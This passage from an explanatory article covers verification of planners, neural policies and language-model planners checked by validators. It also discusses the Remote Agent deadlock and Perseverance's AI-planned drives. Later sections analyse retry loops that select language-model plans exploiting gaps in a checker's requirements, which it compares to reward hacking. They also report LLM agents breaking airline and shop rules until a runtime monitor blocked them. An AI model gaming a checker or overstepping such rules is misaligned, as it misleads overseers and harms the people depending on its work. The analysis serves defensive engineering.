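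The list of verified tools by Abdulaziz and colleagues also includes solvers for Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind the ACAS X tables. Their output is a policy. One of the verified methods is a form of value iteration, which starts with an estimated value *v*(*s*) for each state and repeatedly replaces it with

max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + λ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)].

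Here *r* is the immediate reward, *p* is the probability of each next state, the sum runs over all next states *s*′, and λ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. By a standard theorem, if no value changes by more than δ in the last round, the policy derived from the new values is at most 2λδ/(1 − λ) worse than the best one. With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.18. A proof about the program has to show that its code achieves such a bound, but it cannot show that the probabilities or rewards are right.

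If the model lists every state in a table, the answer is also easy to certify. The solver outputs its values, and a checker performs one more round and measures the change, so verifying the whole solver adds less. For models that describe states by combinations of facts, the table becomes too large. A verified solver exists for these models too, but it uses an approximate method, so its policy may fall short of the best one. Wang and Abdulaziz report that the solver's formal development takes about 35,000 lines and includes a verified checker for the answers of an outside optimisation program.

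### How aviation treats tools

Aviation engineers face the same choice when they use a program to help develop flight software. The main standard for flight software is DO-178C, published by RTCA in 2011, with an identical European version. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A companion document, DO-330, covers tools such as code generators and test programs.

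A tool needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that it can be trusted, only if it replaces or reduces some required work and nobody verifies its output in the ways the standard prescribes. The evidence required then depends on what the tool could do wrong. There are five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool does | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
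|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and engineers also omit other work because of the result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks software, replacing only the check that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a planner on the ground computes a table of emergency manoeuvres, which engineers load into an aircraft as level A software. If they do not verify the table, the planner needs tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), which is about as demanding as developing level A software. If they verify every entry themselves, the planner needs no qualification. If they use a checking program instead, that program needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4. The checker can miss an error but cannot add one to the table, so a bad entry reaches the aircraft only if the planner and the checker both fail.

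A planner that runs in flight is part of the flight software, not a tool in this sense, and its level depends on what happens if it fails. Rejecting a table on the ground causes a delay while engineers repair the planner and run it again. Nobody can do that in flight before the aircraft needs its next manoeuvre, so a missing answer may be as dangerous as a wrong one. The checker also has to work from a starting state supplied by sensors, finish within a fixed time, and run on hardware where a fault in the planner cannot corrupt the checker.

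Recent guidance on AI in aviation deals mainly with machine learning. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks developers to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and provide evidence that the system performs well on new data. It also asks for explanations that users can understand and measures against any remaining risk. In November 2025, EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for public comment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan rather than a set of detailed requirements. In it, the FAA separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation, and favours introducing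 AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

Requirements for training data do not suit a planner that searches a hand-written model. EASA's broader AI roadmap classifies such logic-based programs as AI, but a developer would still have to certify such a planner largely as ordinary software under DO-178C. A supplement to that standard, DO-333, allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. A theorem like Abdulaziz and Kurz's could contribute to the certification evidence. The developer would also have to show that the compiled program on the aircraft's computer matches the verified one and always returns an answer in time.

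## What changes when the planner is a neural network or a language model?

The verified planners described so far are programs that people wrote, so a proof can be built from their steps. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "recharge if the charge is below 9". How much this matters depends on whether the network produces single actions or whole plans.

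A learned policy scores each available action in the current state, and the machine performs the action with the highest score. Engineers usually train such policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. The policy chooses one action at a time, so there is no finished plan to check before the machine moves. In a model without randomness, an engineer can run the policy from a starting state, record its actions and validate them as a plan. But the real machine's state will soon differ slightly from the predicted one, and the policy may then choose a different action.

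A language model can write out a whole plan before the machine moves, and a validator can replay that plan like any other.

### Checking one decision

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, separate checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs. A single-decision check takes a network *f*, a region *X* of possible inputs and a set *Y* of unsafe outputs. It looks for a violation:

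∃*x* ∈ *X*: *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*.

In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. *X* contains every set of distance readings the sensors could give in that position, allowing for error. The policy passes if "forward" doesn't get the highest score for any of them.

The shortcut planner's exception, which sends the inspection robot from B to C at a charge of 5, can be written as a tiny network. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot has just inspected B and has charge *c*. Let driving to the dock always score 0.6, and let driving on to C score

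ReLU(*c* − 4) − 2 × ReLU(*c* − 5) + ReLU(*c* − 6).

This is 1 at a charge of 5, and 0 at charges of 4 or less and 6 or more. The network therefore sends the robot to C at a charge of 5 and to the dock at every other whole-number charge.

If the gauge may give any reading between 6 and 7, a verifier can work out that the first unit ranges from 2 to 3, the second from 1 to 2 and the third from 0 to 1. These ranges give an upper bound of 3 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 2 on the score for C. This is above 0.6, so the check is inconclusive, although the true score is 0 throughout the region. The bound is too high because the calculation treats the units as independent, but all three depend on the same charge. If the verifier splits the region into four equal parts, the bound for each part falls to 0.5, which proves that the robot goes to the dock.

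Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the input. Here all three units are active, so the score is (*c* − 4) − 2(*c* − 5) + (*c* − 6) = 0, and the verifier doesn't need to do any splitting. If the region included a charge of 5, the verifier could return that charge as a counterexample.

Larger networks are much harder to check. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard. In the tests that Marzari and colleagues compare, tools that compute bounds scaled better than exact solvers with the number of checks. The gap is even larger when the task is to find every input that leads to an unsafe decision. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and one based on sampling found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error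 of 0.06%.

A single-decision check also requires someone to specify which decisions are unsafe. Driving from B to C with a charge of 5 is unsafe only because of what follows. To forbid it, an engineer has to work out that the robot needs 7 units at B to drive to C, inspect it and get home. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, object to hand-picked requirements because these ignore how the controller's actions change its later inputs. A policy can pass every single-decision check and still fail over a long run as small errors add up. It can also fail a check in a state that never arises, as the shortcut planner would if every mission began with a charge of 10.

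### Following a policy through its runs

To check every run, a verifier has to combine the network with the domain model. The policy selects only one action in each state, so there are fewer runs than the model alone allows. But finding which actions the network can select across a large set of states is hard, and Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) point out in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that this difficulty compounds state explosion.

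Their method groups states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. It works on models whose variables are whole numbers with fixed limits and whose conditions and effects use only linear arithmetic (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2021). The inspection robot's model fits this description.

Suppose a network has learned to behave exactly like the homing planner, and we want to prove that it obeys the charge rule on missions that start with a charge of 10. We begin with two predicates, "away from the dock" and "charge at least 2", and proceed as follows:

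1. Find the group that contains the starting state. Here it is "at the dock, charge at least 2".
2. For each action and each possible next group, ask a solver whether the current group contains a state in which the action is possible, the network selects it, and the result is in the next group. If so, record that transition.
3. Repeat step 2 for each new group. If the search ends without reaching an unsafe group, the policy is safe, because every real run stays within the recorded groups.
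4. If the search reaches an unsafe group, look for a real run that follows the same path. If there is one, it is a counterexample. If not, add a predicate that rules out the path and start again.

The unsafe group is "away from the dock, charge below 2". The model alone allows the robot to leave the dock with a charge of 3 and arrive at B with 0, so an abstraction that ignored the network would report a violation. The solver rules out this trip because the network never sends the robot out with a charge below 9.

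The next false alarm is harder to avoid. The group "away from the dock, charge at least 2" includes a robot at an uninspected site with a charge of 2. The network would inspect the site, and the charge would fall to 1. In reality the robot always arrives with at least 6, so we add the predicate "charge at least 6". The search can then inspect the same site repeatedly until the charge is too low, because no predicate records that the site is done. Adding "this site still needs inspecting" prevents that, and the search ends with six groups:

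| Group | What the network may do next |
|---|---|
| Dock, charge 6 or more | Recharge, drive to an uninspected site, or stop |
| Uninspected site, charge 6 or more | Inspect |
| Inspected site, charge 6 or more | Drive to the dock |
| Inspected site, charge 2 to 5 | Drive to the dock |
| Dock, charge 2 to 5 | Recharge or stop |
| Dock, charge below 2 | Recharge or stop |

The robot is not away from the dock with a charge below 2 in any of these groups, so the policy obeys the rule at every state the model records. The same six groups would be enough for 50 sites if the network still behaved this way, but each solver query would involve a larger network.

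In the 2022 method, people had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* and had to handle a new kind of false alarm. Suppose we apply the six groups to the shortcut network, again starting from a charge of 10. The group "inspected site, charge 2 to 5" includes a charge of 5, at which the network sends the robot to C, so the search finds a path to a violation. In the real run, the robot has a charge of 6 after inspecting B. The model's preconditions still allow the drive to C, but the network sends the robot to the dock. The tool therefore has to test the network's decisions along the path as well as the actions' preconditions.

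*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) summarises the 2022 experiments, which used standard planning problems with added unsafe conditions and uncertain outcomes. The method outperformed abstraction that ignored the policy, and it worked on more problems than listing every state or searching for violations within a fixed number of steps. In the 2023 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues compared the automated version with encoding the network for nuXmv, the model checker that did best on the unsolvable temporal problems in the previous section. Only the automated version proved any policy safe.

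The method needs the network's weights and a formal model of its environment, and most of the techniques that speed it up work only for ReLU networks. A proof also covers only one set of weights, so engineers must repeat the verification whenever they retrain the policy. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce the work of verification by choosing predicates to suit the particular policy. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilistic models.

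### When outcomes are uncertain

In a model with random disturbances, almost any policy may have a tiny chance of failure, so a verdict of "unsafe" is not very informative. Katz and colleagues instead calculated an upper bound on the probability of failure for neural networks loosely based on the ACAS X collision-avoidance system.

They divide the possible inputs into cells. For each cell *c*, a network verifier finds the set *A*(*c*) of actions that the network might select somewhere in the cell. The bound on the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is then

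Pr(*c*) = max over *a* in *A*(*c*) of Σ *T*(*c*′ | *c*, *a*) Pr(*c*′).

Here *T* gives the probability of moving to each next cell *c*′, and any cell that overlaps an unsafe state has a failure probability of 1. The calculation resembles value iteration, with the probability of failure in place of a reward. If an action could lead to several cells depending on where in *c* the aircraft starts, *T* assigns that outcome to the worst of them.

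Suppose the network selects "climb" in most of a cell, with a 1% risk of collision, and "descend" in one corner, with a 20% risk. The risk bound for the whole cell is then 20%. Smaller cells reduce the overestimate, but dividing each of five inputs into 20 parts creates 3.2 million cells. Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell only if the network might select more than one action in it. They first run the network at the cell's corners. If it selects different actions at two corners, the cell needs splitting, and they can skip the much slower verifier.

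The method in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits the inputs into parts until the network always or never selects a given action in each part, or until the parts reach a minimum size. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to policies that select actions at random. It calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of each action in each part and follows the consequences for a fixed number of steps, so its guarantee covers only those steps.

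Engineers can also sample runs of the policy in a model and use the statistical bounds described earlier. Mazouni and colleagues describe a tool that does this on a simplified driving problem. The tool only needs to run the network, so it works for networks of any design.

### How large a policy can engineers verify?

Marzari and colleagues report benchmarks on small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. The policies are fully connected ReLU networks, the simplest common design. Only three of the methods they compare cover more than one step, and no standard benchmarks exist for comparing such methods.

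Policies with memory are harder to verify because the same input can lead to different actions. If a robot stores which corridor was blocked, a verifier has to determine which memories can arise. Including impossible memories causes false alarms, while following every possible history may take too long. With several robots, the number of combinations to check grows further.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, cause further problems because they take in histories of varying length and their calculations do not consist of the straight-line pieces that ReLU verifiers rely on. Robotics researchers increasingly use related models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed safety research on robots that handle objects and found limited evidence for methods that make the policy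 itself safe, and weak formal support for long tasks involving physical contact. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the complexity that makes learned policies capable also makes them hard to analyse. For the largest policies, engineers therefore depend mainly on testing and on safeguards during operation.

### A language model with a validator

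A validator checks only the plan, so the size of the language model that wrote it makes no difference to the cost of the check. Most systems that combine the two use a loop:

1. A person or a language model translates the task into a domain model, a starting state and a goal.
2. The language model writes a plan.
3. The validator replays the plan.
4. If the plan fails, the system gives the language model the first failing action and the reason.
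5. The language model tries again, until the validator accepts a plan or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, tested this loop and a variant that intervenes earlier. They used three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 500 tasks from five standard planning problems. The variant pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively" and has it write out the plan implied by its reasoning so far. VAL checks that plan. If it is valid, the system stops and returns it. If an action in it is impossible, the system adds the error to the model's reasoning. These are the percentages of tasks for which each method produced a valid plan:

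| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Up to three rounds, feedback after each | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Feedback during the reasoning, one round | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Feedback during the reasoning, up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Early intervention helps partly because the model can find a valid plan and then abandon it. Without feedback, the largest model failed on 32 of 100 lift-scheduling tasks, and in 27 of those its reasoning had contained a valid plan. The models were also poor at detecting their own errors. When an intermediate plan contained an impossible action, they revised it at the next checkpoint less than 37% of the time.

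Releasing only validated plans makes the system sound relative to the domain model but not complete. Even the best combination failed on 8 of the 500 tasks, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 500 from the same formal descriptions. Xu and colleagues argue that language models are more useful where a checker exists but no ready-made planner does. Their example is VirtualHome, a household-task simulator, where feedback raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 69%.

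The loop can also handle plans with branches. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. The verifier checks that every action's preconditions hold, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the company's rules. With GPT-5.4-mini as the planner, 65 of 68 airline plans passed within eight retries when the model could build them from a library of verified parts, compared with 38 of 60 without the library.

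In this system, a language model also carries out the plan and may not follow it. On 50 airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Violations fell to zero once a monitor blocked forbidden actions. That result follows largely from the design, since the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations.

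### Who wrote the formal task?

The validator checks the plan against the formal task produced in the first step of the loop, so it can accept a wrong plan if that task is wrong. Suppose someone asks the inspection robot to "do the usual round of B and C", which everyone on site takes to include coming back. A language model might omit the return from the formal goal, and the validator would accept a four-action plan that leaves the robot at C. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover omissions or errors in the formal task. In their demonstration with a real robotic arm, a model that interprets images produced the formal starting state from a photograph, so a misread photograph could lead to a valid plan for the wrong arrangement of blocks.

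Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how well language models translate. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received planning tasks and proposed plans in ordinary English, and had to turn each into a formal model and a temporal-logic requirement. A model checker then decided whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly:

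| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Translations the model checker could not use | 34.61% | 6.87% |
| Correct verdicts from the usable translations | 52.06% | 95.89% |
| Correct verdicts when the model judged directly | 80.37% | 99.59% |

If unusable translations count as failures, the formal route with GPT-5 gave the right answer about 89% of the time, well below the accuracy of GPT-5's direct judgement. With GPT-4o, the usable translations gave the right answer only slightly more than half the time. The advantage of a formal translation is that a person can read it, correct it and run the check again. If nobody reads the translation, the model checker adds little protection against mistakes in it.

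Unusable translations are fairly harmless because the model checker reports an error, but a translation that is well formed and wrong is more dangerous. Ramani and colleagues found that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. About 0.6% of the plans that the formal route accepted with GPT-5 were invalid. The rate of faulty translations may be higher, since a faulty translation can still produce the right verdict by chance.

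Human review reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules for their three sets of tasks, then compared the drafts with the written policies clause by clause. This took a few hours for each set and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They later audited the results and still found wrong and missing rules. Engineers can also test a translation with plans that should fail. If the checker accepts a plan that leaves the robot at C, the translated goal is incomplete.

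### Judges that predict the verdict

VAL checks plans against a fixed definition of validity. When GPT-5 judges a plan directly, it predicts whether the plan is valid and may be wrong even if the task description is perfect. Language-model judges are attractive because many rules, such as "drive considerately near schools", have no agreed formal version.

In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) try to estimate when a judge of this kind is right. A language model takes a plan and a rule in ordinary English and gives a verdict with reasons. A second, small network, trained on examples labelled by a model checker, maps the plan and the reasons to a point in a space where right and wrong verdicts form separate clusters. The distance from the nearest cluster's centre gives an estimated probability that the verdict is correct. In tests on simulated and real driving, indoor navigation and drone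 flight, accuracy was above 90%.

The "probabilistic guarantee" is this estimated probability, and it depends on new plans resembling the ones used to calibrate it. Yang and colleagues also use the estimate to train the planner, favouring plans that probably comply, which raised the share of rule-compliant plans by up to 15%. But the trained planner produces different plans, so the calibration may no longer apply. Checking this would require labelling a sample of the new plans with the model checker.

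### Selection against the checker

A loop that retries until the checker accepts a plan also selects for plans that exploit gaps in the requirement. Suppose that the goal leaves out the return to the dock, and that a language model's draft plans fall into three kinds:

| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does what people wanted | 10% | Accept |
| Passes only because of the gap | 1% | Accept |
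| Breaks a stated requirement | 89% | Reject |

With a single draft, the chance of accepting a bad plan is 1%. If the system keeps drawing drafts until one passes, the chance rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. In general, if a share *g* of the drafts are good and a share *e* exploit a gap, the share of accepted plans that exploit it is *e*/(*g* + *e*). On a harder task, where only 0.1% of drafts are good but 1% still exploit the gap, 10 of every 11 accepted plans are bad.

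Picking the shortest of several accepted plans can make this worse, because the four-action plan that strands the robot is shorter than the seven-action plan that brings it home. If the system picks the shortest of ten accepted plans on the easier task, there is a 61% chance that its choice exploits the gap. Feedback does not help, because the error messages cover only the written requirements. If engineers train the model on its accepted plans, it may learn to exploit the gap more often. A similar problem in reinforcement learning is called reward hacking, and Manganaris and colleagues list it among the reasons why reward functions alone do not ensure safe behaviour.

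Conventional planners also exploit gaps in the specification. If the goal doesn't require the robot to return to its dock, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will leave it stranded on the first attempt. A language model may include the return because it has learned from human writing that robots usually go back to their docks. But a loop that selects plans only for acceptance does nothing to preserve this behavior.

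Engineers can reduce the problem by making the model and the requirements stricter, and adding "at the dock" to the goal removes this particular gap. For gaps that nobody has noticed, they can run a second check only on plans that the first has accepted, and never use its results as feedback. If the second check catches 90% of the exploiting plans and rejects no good ones, the share of bad plans in the first example falls from 9% to about 1%. If its results go back to the planner, the loop starts selecting for plans that pass the second check too. The second check also needs different gaps from the first. If the same language model drafted both sets of requirements, it may have left the same thing out of each, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

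People can also read a random sample of the accepted plans. If 1 in 11 plans exploits a gap, a sample of 32 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000.

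## What can go wrong between a correct plan and the physical outcome?

Even if the requirement has no gaps, a plan that is correct in the model can fail on the machine. The battery may drain faster than the model predicts, or the software that executes the plan may stop halfway through.

### The assumptions that link model and machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from model to machine as an inference. Let *m* be the model, *x* the data and tools that engineers used during design, *w* the real machine and *e* the conditions it meets in operation. Let Ĝ be a guarantee about the model, *G* the corresponding claim about the machine, and *A* the assumptions that connect the two. Reading ⊨ as "satisfies", the inference is

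(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*).

A plan validator or model checker can establish the first part. The second part compares a formal description with a physical object, so it needs measurements as well as proofs. Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if evidence could show it to be false, which rules out "the environment behaves reasonably". If an assumption is false, the inference no longer supports *G*, although the machine may still behave well.

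To find out what researchers assume in practice, Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of machines run by software. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Each assumption could have several labels, and they assigned 637 in all:

| Kind of assumption | Share of labels | Example for the inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| How the model simplifies the system | 35.5% | The robot is always at the dock, B or C |
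| How closely the model matches the machine | 14.3% | A move uses 3 units of charge |
| Outside tools and data | 10.0% | The floor plan in the simulator is up to date |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The gauge is right to within half a unit |
| Surroundings | 7.1% | Nobody blocks the corridor |
| Starting state | 6.0% | The mission begins with a charge of 10 |
| Everything else, including timing, neural networks, human behaviour and tampering | 18.6% | The executive sends each command on time |

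Safety was the most common guarantee, but papers that claimed it seldom stated how good the sensors had to be. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. One exception they cite proves safety provided that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements go missing, a condition an engineer can test. Papers were also vague about neural networks, usually treating them as just another mathematical function. Many safety claims held only for certain starting states, but a reader could easily mistake them for general claims.

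These percentages describe what researchers wrote, not what engineers check on real machines. The labelling relied partly on judgement, and a paper may omit an assumption for lack of space. Li and colleagues also excluded research on security and on interaction with people, which partly explains why faults, tampering and human behaviour together make up only about 2% of the labels.

A robot's own actions can make an assumption behind its plans false. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a robot that plans from a stored three-dimensional scene, which is out of date once the robot moves an object. The system therefore predicts the change and updates the affected part of the scene before the robot plans its next task.

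### A robot that obeys its rule and never comes home

Suppose the validator has accepted the seven-action plan, but somebody has laid thick carpet, and a move now uses 5 units of the inspection robot's charge instead of the model's 3. The robot leaves the dock with 10 units, reaches B with 5 and has 4 left after the inspection. The drive home needs only 3 units in the model, so the executive sends the command. But the motor controller estimates that 4 units are too few for the distance and does not start the move.

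The robot is now stranded at B with a charge of 4. Its log still meets the charge rule, with a margin of 2, and will keep meeting it if the robot uses no charge while it stands still. The robot never reaches the plan's goal, but checking the log would detect this only if the requirements included a deadline for the return.

The outcome depends on the real cost of a move in an unexpected way:

| Real cost of a move | Charge after inspecting B | What happens next | Charge rule | Goal |
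|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | The robot reaches the dock with 3 | Met | Reached |
| 4 | 5 | The robot reaches the dock with 1 | Broken on the way home | Reached |
| 5 | 4 | The robot cannot leave B | Met | Never reached |

Judged by the charge rule alone, the outcome looks better when the trip home needs 5 units of charge than when it needs 4, partly because the motor controller blocks the 5-unit trip. Otherwise, the robot would stop with a flat battery four-fifths of the way home and break the rule as well.

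The plan can work even if the model's figure for the charge used by a move is inexact. A trip out and back with one inspection leaves 9 − 2*c* units if each move uses *c*. The robot gets home if *c* is at most 4.5, and it obeys the charge rule all the way if *c* is at most 3.5. Engineers can therefore replace "a move uses 3 units", which is never exactly true of a real battery, with "no move uses more than 3.5 units". The plan still works under this weaker assumption, which is easier to test.

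Li and colleagues recommend reporting such evidence with two separate probabilities, one for the risk in a single run and one for the risk that the data were misleading:

Pr_data[Pr_run[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose engineers measure 300 randomly chosen moves and none has a cost above 3.5. By the zero-failure bound, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of moves exceed that cost. The seven-action plan includes four moves, so at most 4% of missions should include a move that exceeds it, which gives α = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. If the engineers took all their measurements before the carpet was laid, though, the calculation does not apply to the robot's present surroundings.

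A monitor that compared the predicted charge with the gauge would detect the error when the robot first reached B, with 5 units instead of the predicted 7. The robot would then have just enough charge to get home if it skipped the inspection, although it would break the charge rule on the way.

### Remote Agent's deadlock

On Deep Space 1, the plan was correct but the executive failed to carry it out. Two years before the flight, in April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used the model checker Spin to analyse the executive's core services, which manage tasks and their locks. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a few tasks. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. Spin typically explored 3,000 to 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and needed at most 20 seconds.

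The analysis found five errors. One allowed a task to end without releasing its lock. Three violated the requirement that tasks relying on a broken condition eventually stop, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The programmers said they would probably not have found these errors without it. All five were also in the real code. However, Havelund and colleagues had simplified the code informally, without proving that the model kept every error, so they may have missed others.

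One of the errors was in a background process that looked for broken conditions. The process checked whether anything had changed since its last inspection, and if nothing had, it went to sleep until the next signal. If a change occurred after the check but before the process fell asleep, the process missed the signal and did not detect the broken condition. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the check and the start of the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

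Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. According to Nayak and colleagues, the planner generated its first plan correctly, even though its problem differed slightly from the one in the ground tests because the file of asteroid targets on board was different. The executive carried out the plan without trouble until the next morning, when the engineers realised at about 7 a.m. that it had not sent the expected command to stop the ion engine.

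Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for the other. The faulty code allowed this sequence:

1. The first task checks for a new signal from the second, finds none and decides to wait.
2. Before the first task starts waiting, the second sends its signal.
3. The first task starts waiting for a signal that has already come and gone.
4. The second task waits for a reply, which the first will send only after it wakes up.

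Neither task could continue. The error followed the same pattern as the one in the background process, a check followed by a wait with an unprotected gap between them. It occurred in a different part of the executive, in code written after the 1997 analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues had set out to evaluate the method, not to validate Remote Agent, and lacked the resources to model the whole executive.

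Checking the plan could not have prevented the failure, because the fault was in the code that executes plans. Ground tests had not revealed the fault either, although the tasks had run through this sequence thousands of times. The 300 hours of tests without a failure were still consistent with a failure rate of about 1% per hour, which would mean about an 18% chance of a failure within 20 hours. The flight also created timing conditions that the testers had not anticipated, so the ground tests were even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

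After the failure, Havelund's group spent a weekend trying to find the bug from the source code. They knew only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others received these lines without being told where the suspected error was, built a small model in Java and ran a model checker on it. By Sunday morning the checker had found a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

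This experiment shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected bug. It is weaker evidence that the tool would have found the bug unaided, because several people in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The case as a whole is strong evidence that model checking can find timing faults that long tests miss, provided somebody models the code where they occur.

Deep Space 1's managers decided not to install a fix, because the engineers had not had time to test it thoroughly and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to happen again. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday in a six-hour run with the bug unfixed.

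The planner's tests allowed at most 20 minutes for the spacecraft to turn, but a real turn could take over an hour. This was one reason engineers kept finding new problems in early 1999. In most of these cases, the planner could not find a plan within its time limit. The engineers then redesigned the scenario and tested 88 more cases with different starting times. They estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times and prepared a procedure in case it did.

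### Perseverance's drives in December 2025

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that a language model had proposed. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so people on Earth cannot steer it as it drives. They normally choose waypoints no more than 100 metres apart and send the whole route at once. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a press release from JPL, which operates the rover, reports that Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints for these two drives from orbital images and terrain slope data.

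The press release states that human route planners had no input, but other accounts show that they did. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, and the engineers divided the route more finely there.

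According to the caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, human drivers planned the first stretch of the second drive using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through the mission's "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables. JPL says the purpose was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes the

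 check as projecting the rover's positions and predicting hazards along the route. Checking software compatibility depends mainly on whether the simulated rover runs the commands as the real one would. Predicting hazards also depends on the terrain data, because a simulation cannot predict a collision with a rock missing from its map.

Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* reports that Perseverance drove 759 metres to cross a boulder field in 2023, avoiding rocks that did not appear in the orbital images used to plan the route. The straight-line distance was 520 metres.

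The rover's onboard navigation software chooses the path between waypoints. JPL's animation *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the software comparing possible paths from moment to moment during the second December drive and building a height map from data it collects on the way. The software may choose paths only within "keep-in zones" marked on the map. The driven path may therefore differ from the simulated one, so a safety argument has to cover every path the software might choose within the zones.

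NASA's map of the second drive shows both the planned and driven paths. NASA describes the driven path as "very closely matching" the planned one but doesn't give a distance. The match suggests that the waypoints were practical. It does not establish how the rover would have done on Claude's original route, because the engineers changed that route before the drive.

The two drives are good evidence that a language model can draft a usable route when engineers review it, a simulator tests the commands and onboard software avoids local obstacles. They provide little evidence about the model's routes without these protections. By the zero-failure bound, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The sources contain no comparison with routes that people drew for the same ground. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports the engineers' estimate that Claude could halve planning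 time, but that estimate concerns labour rather than the quality of the routes.

### When the log is wrong

Engineers used recorded traces from the drives and the Remote Agent experiment to work out what had happened. But a recorded trace can be wrong. A checker establishes only that the trace meets a requirement, so concluding that the real run met it also requires assuming that the trace is close enough to the real run.

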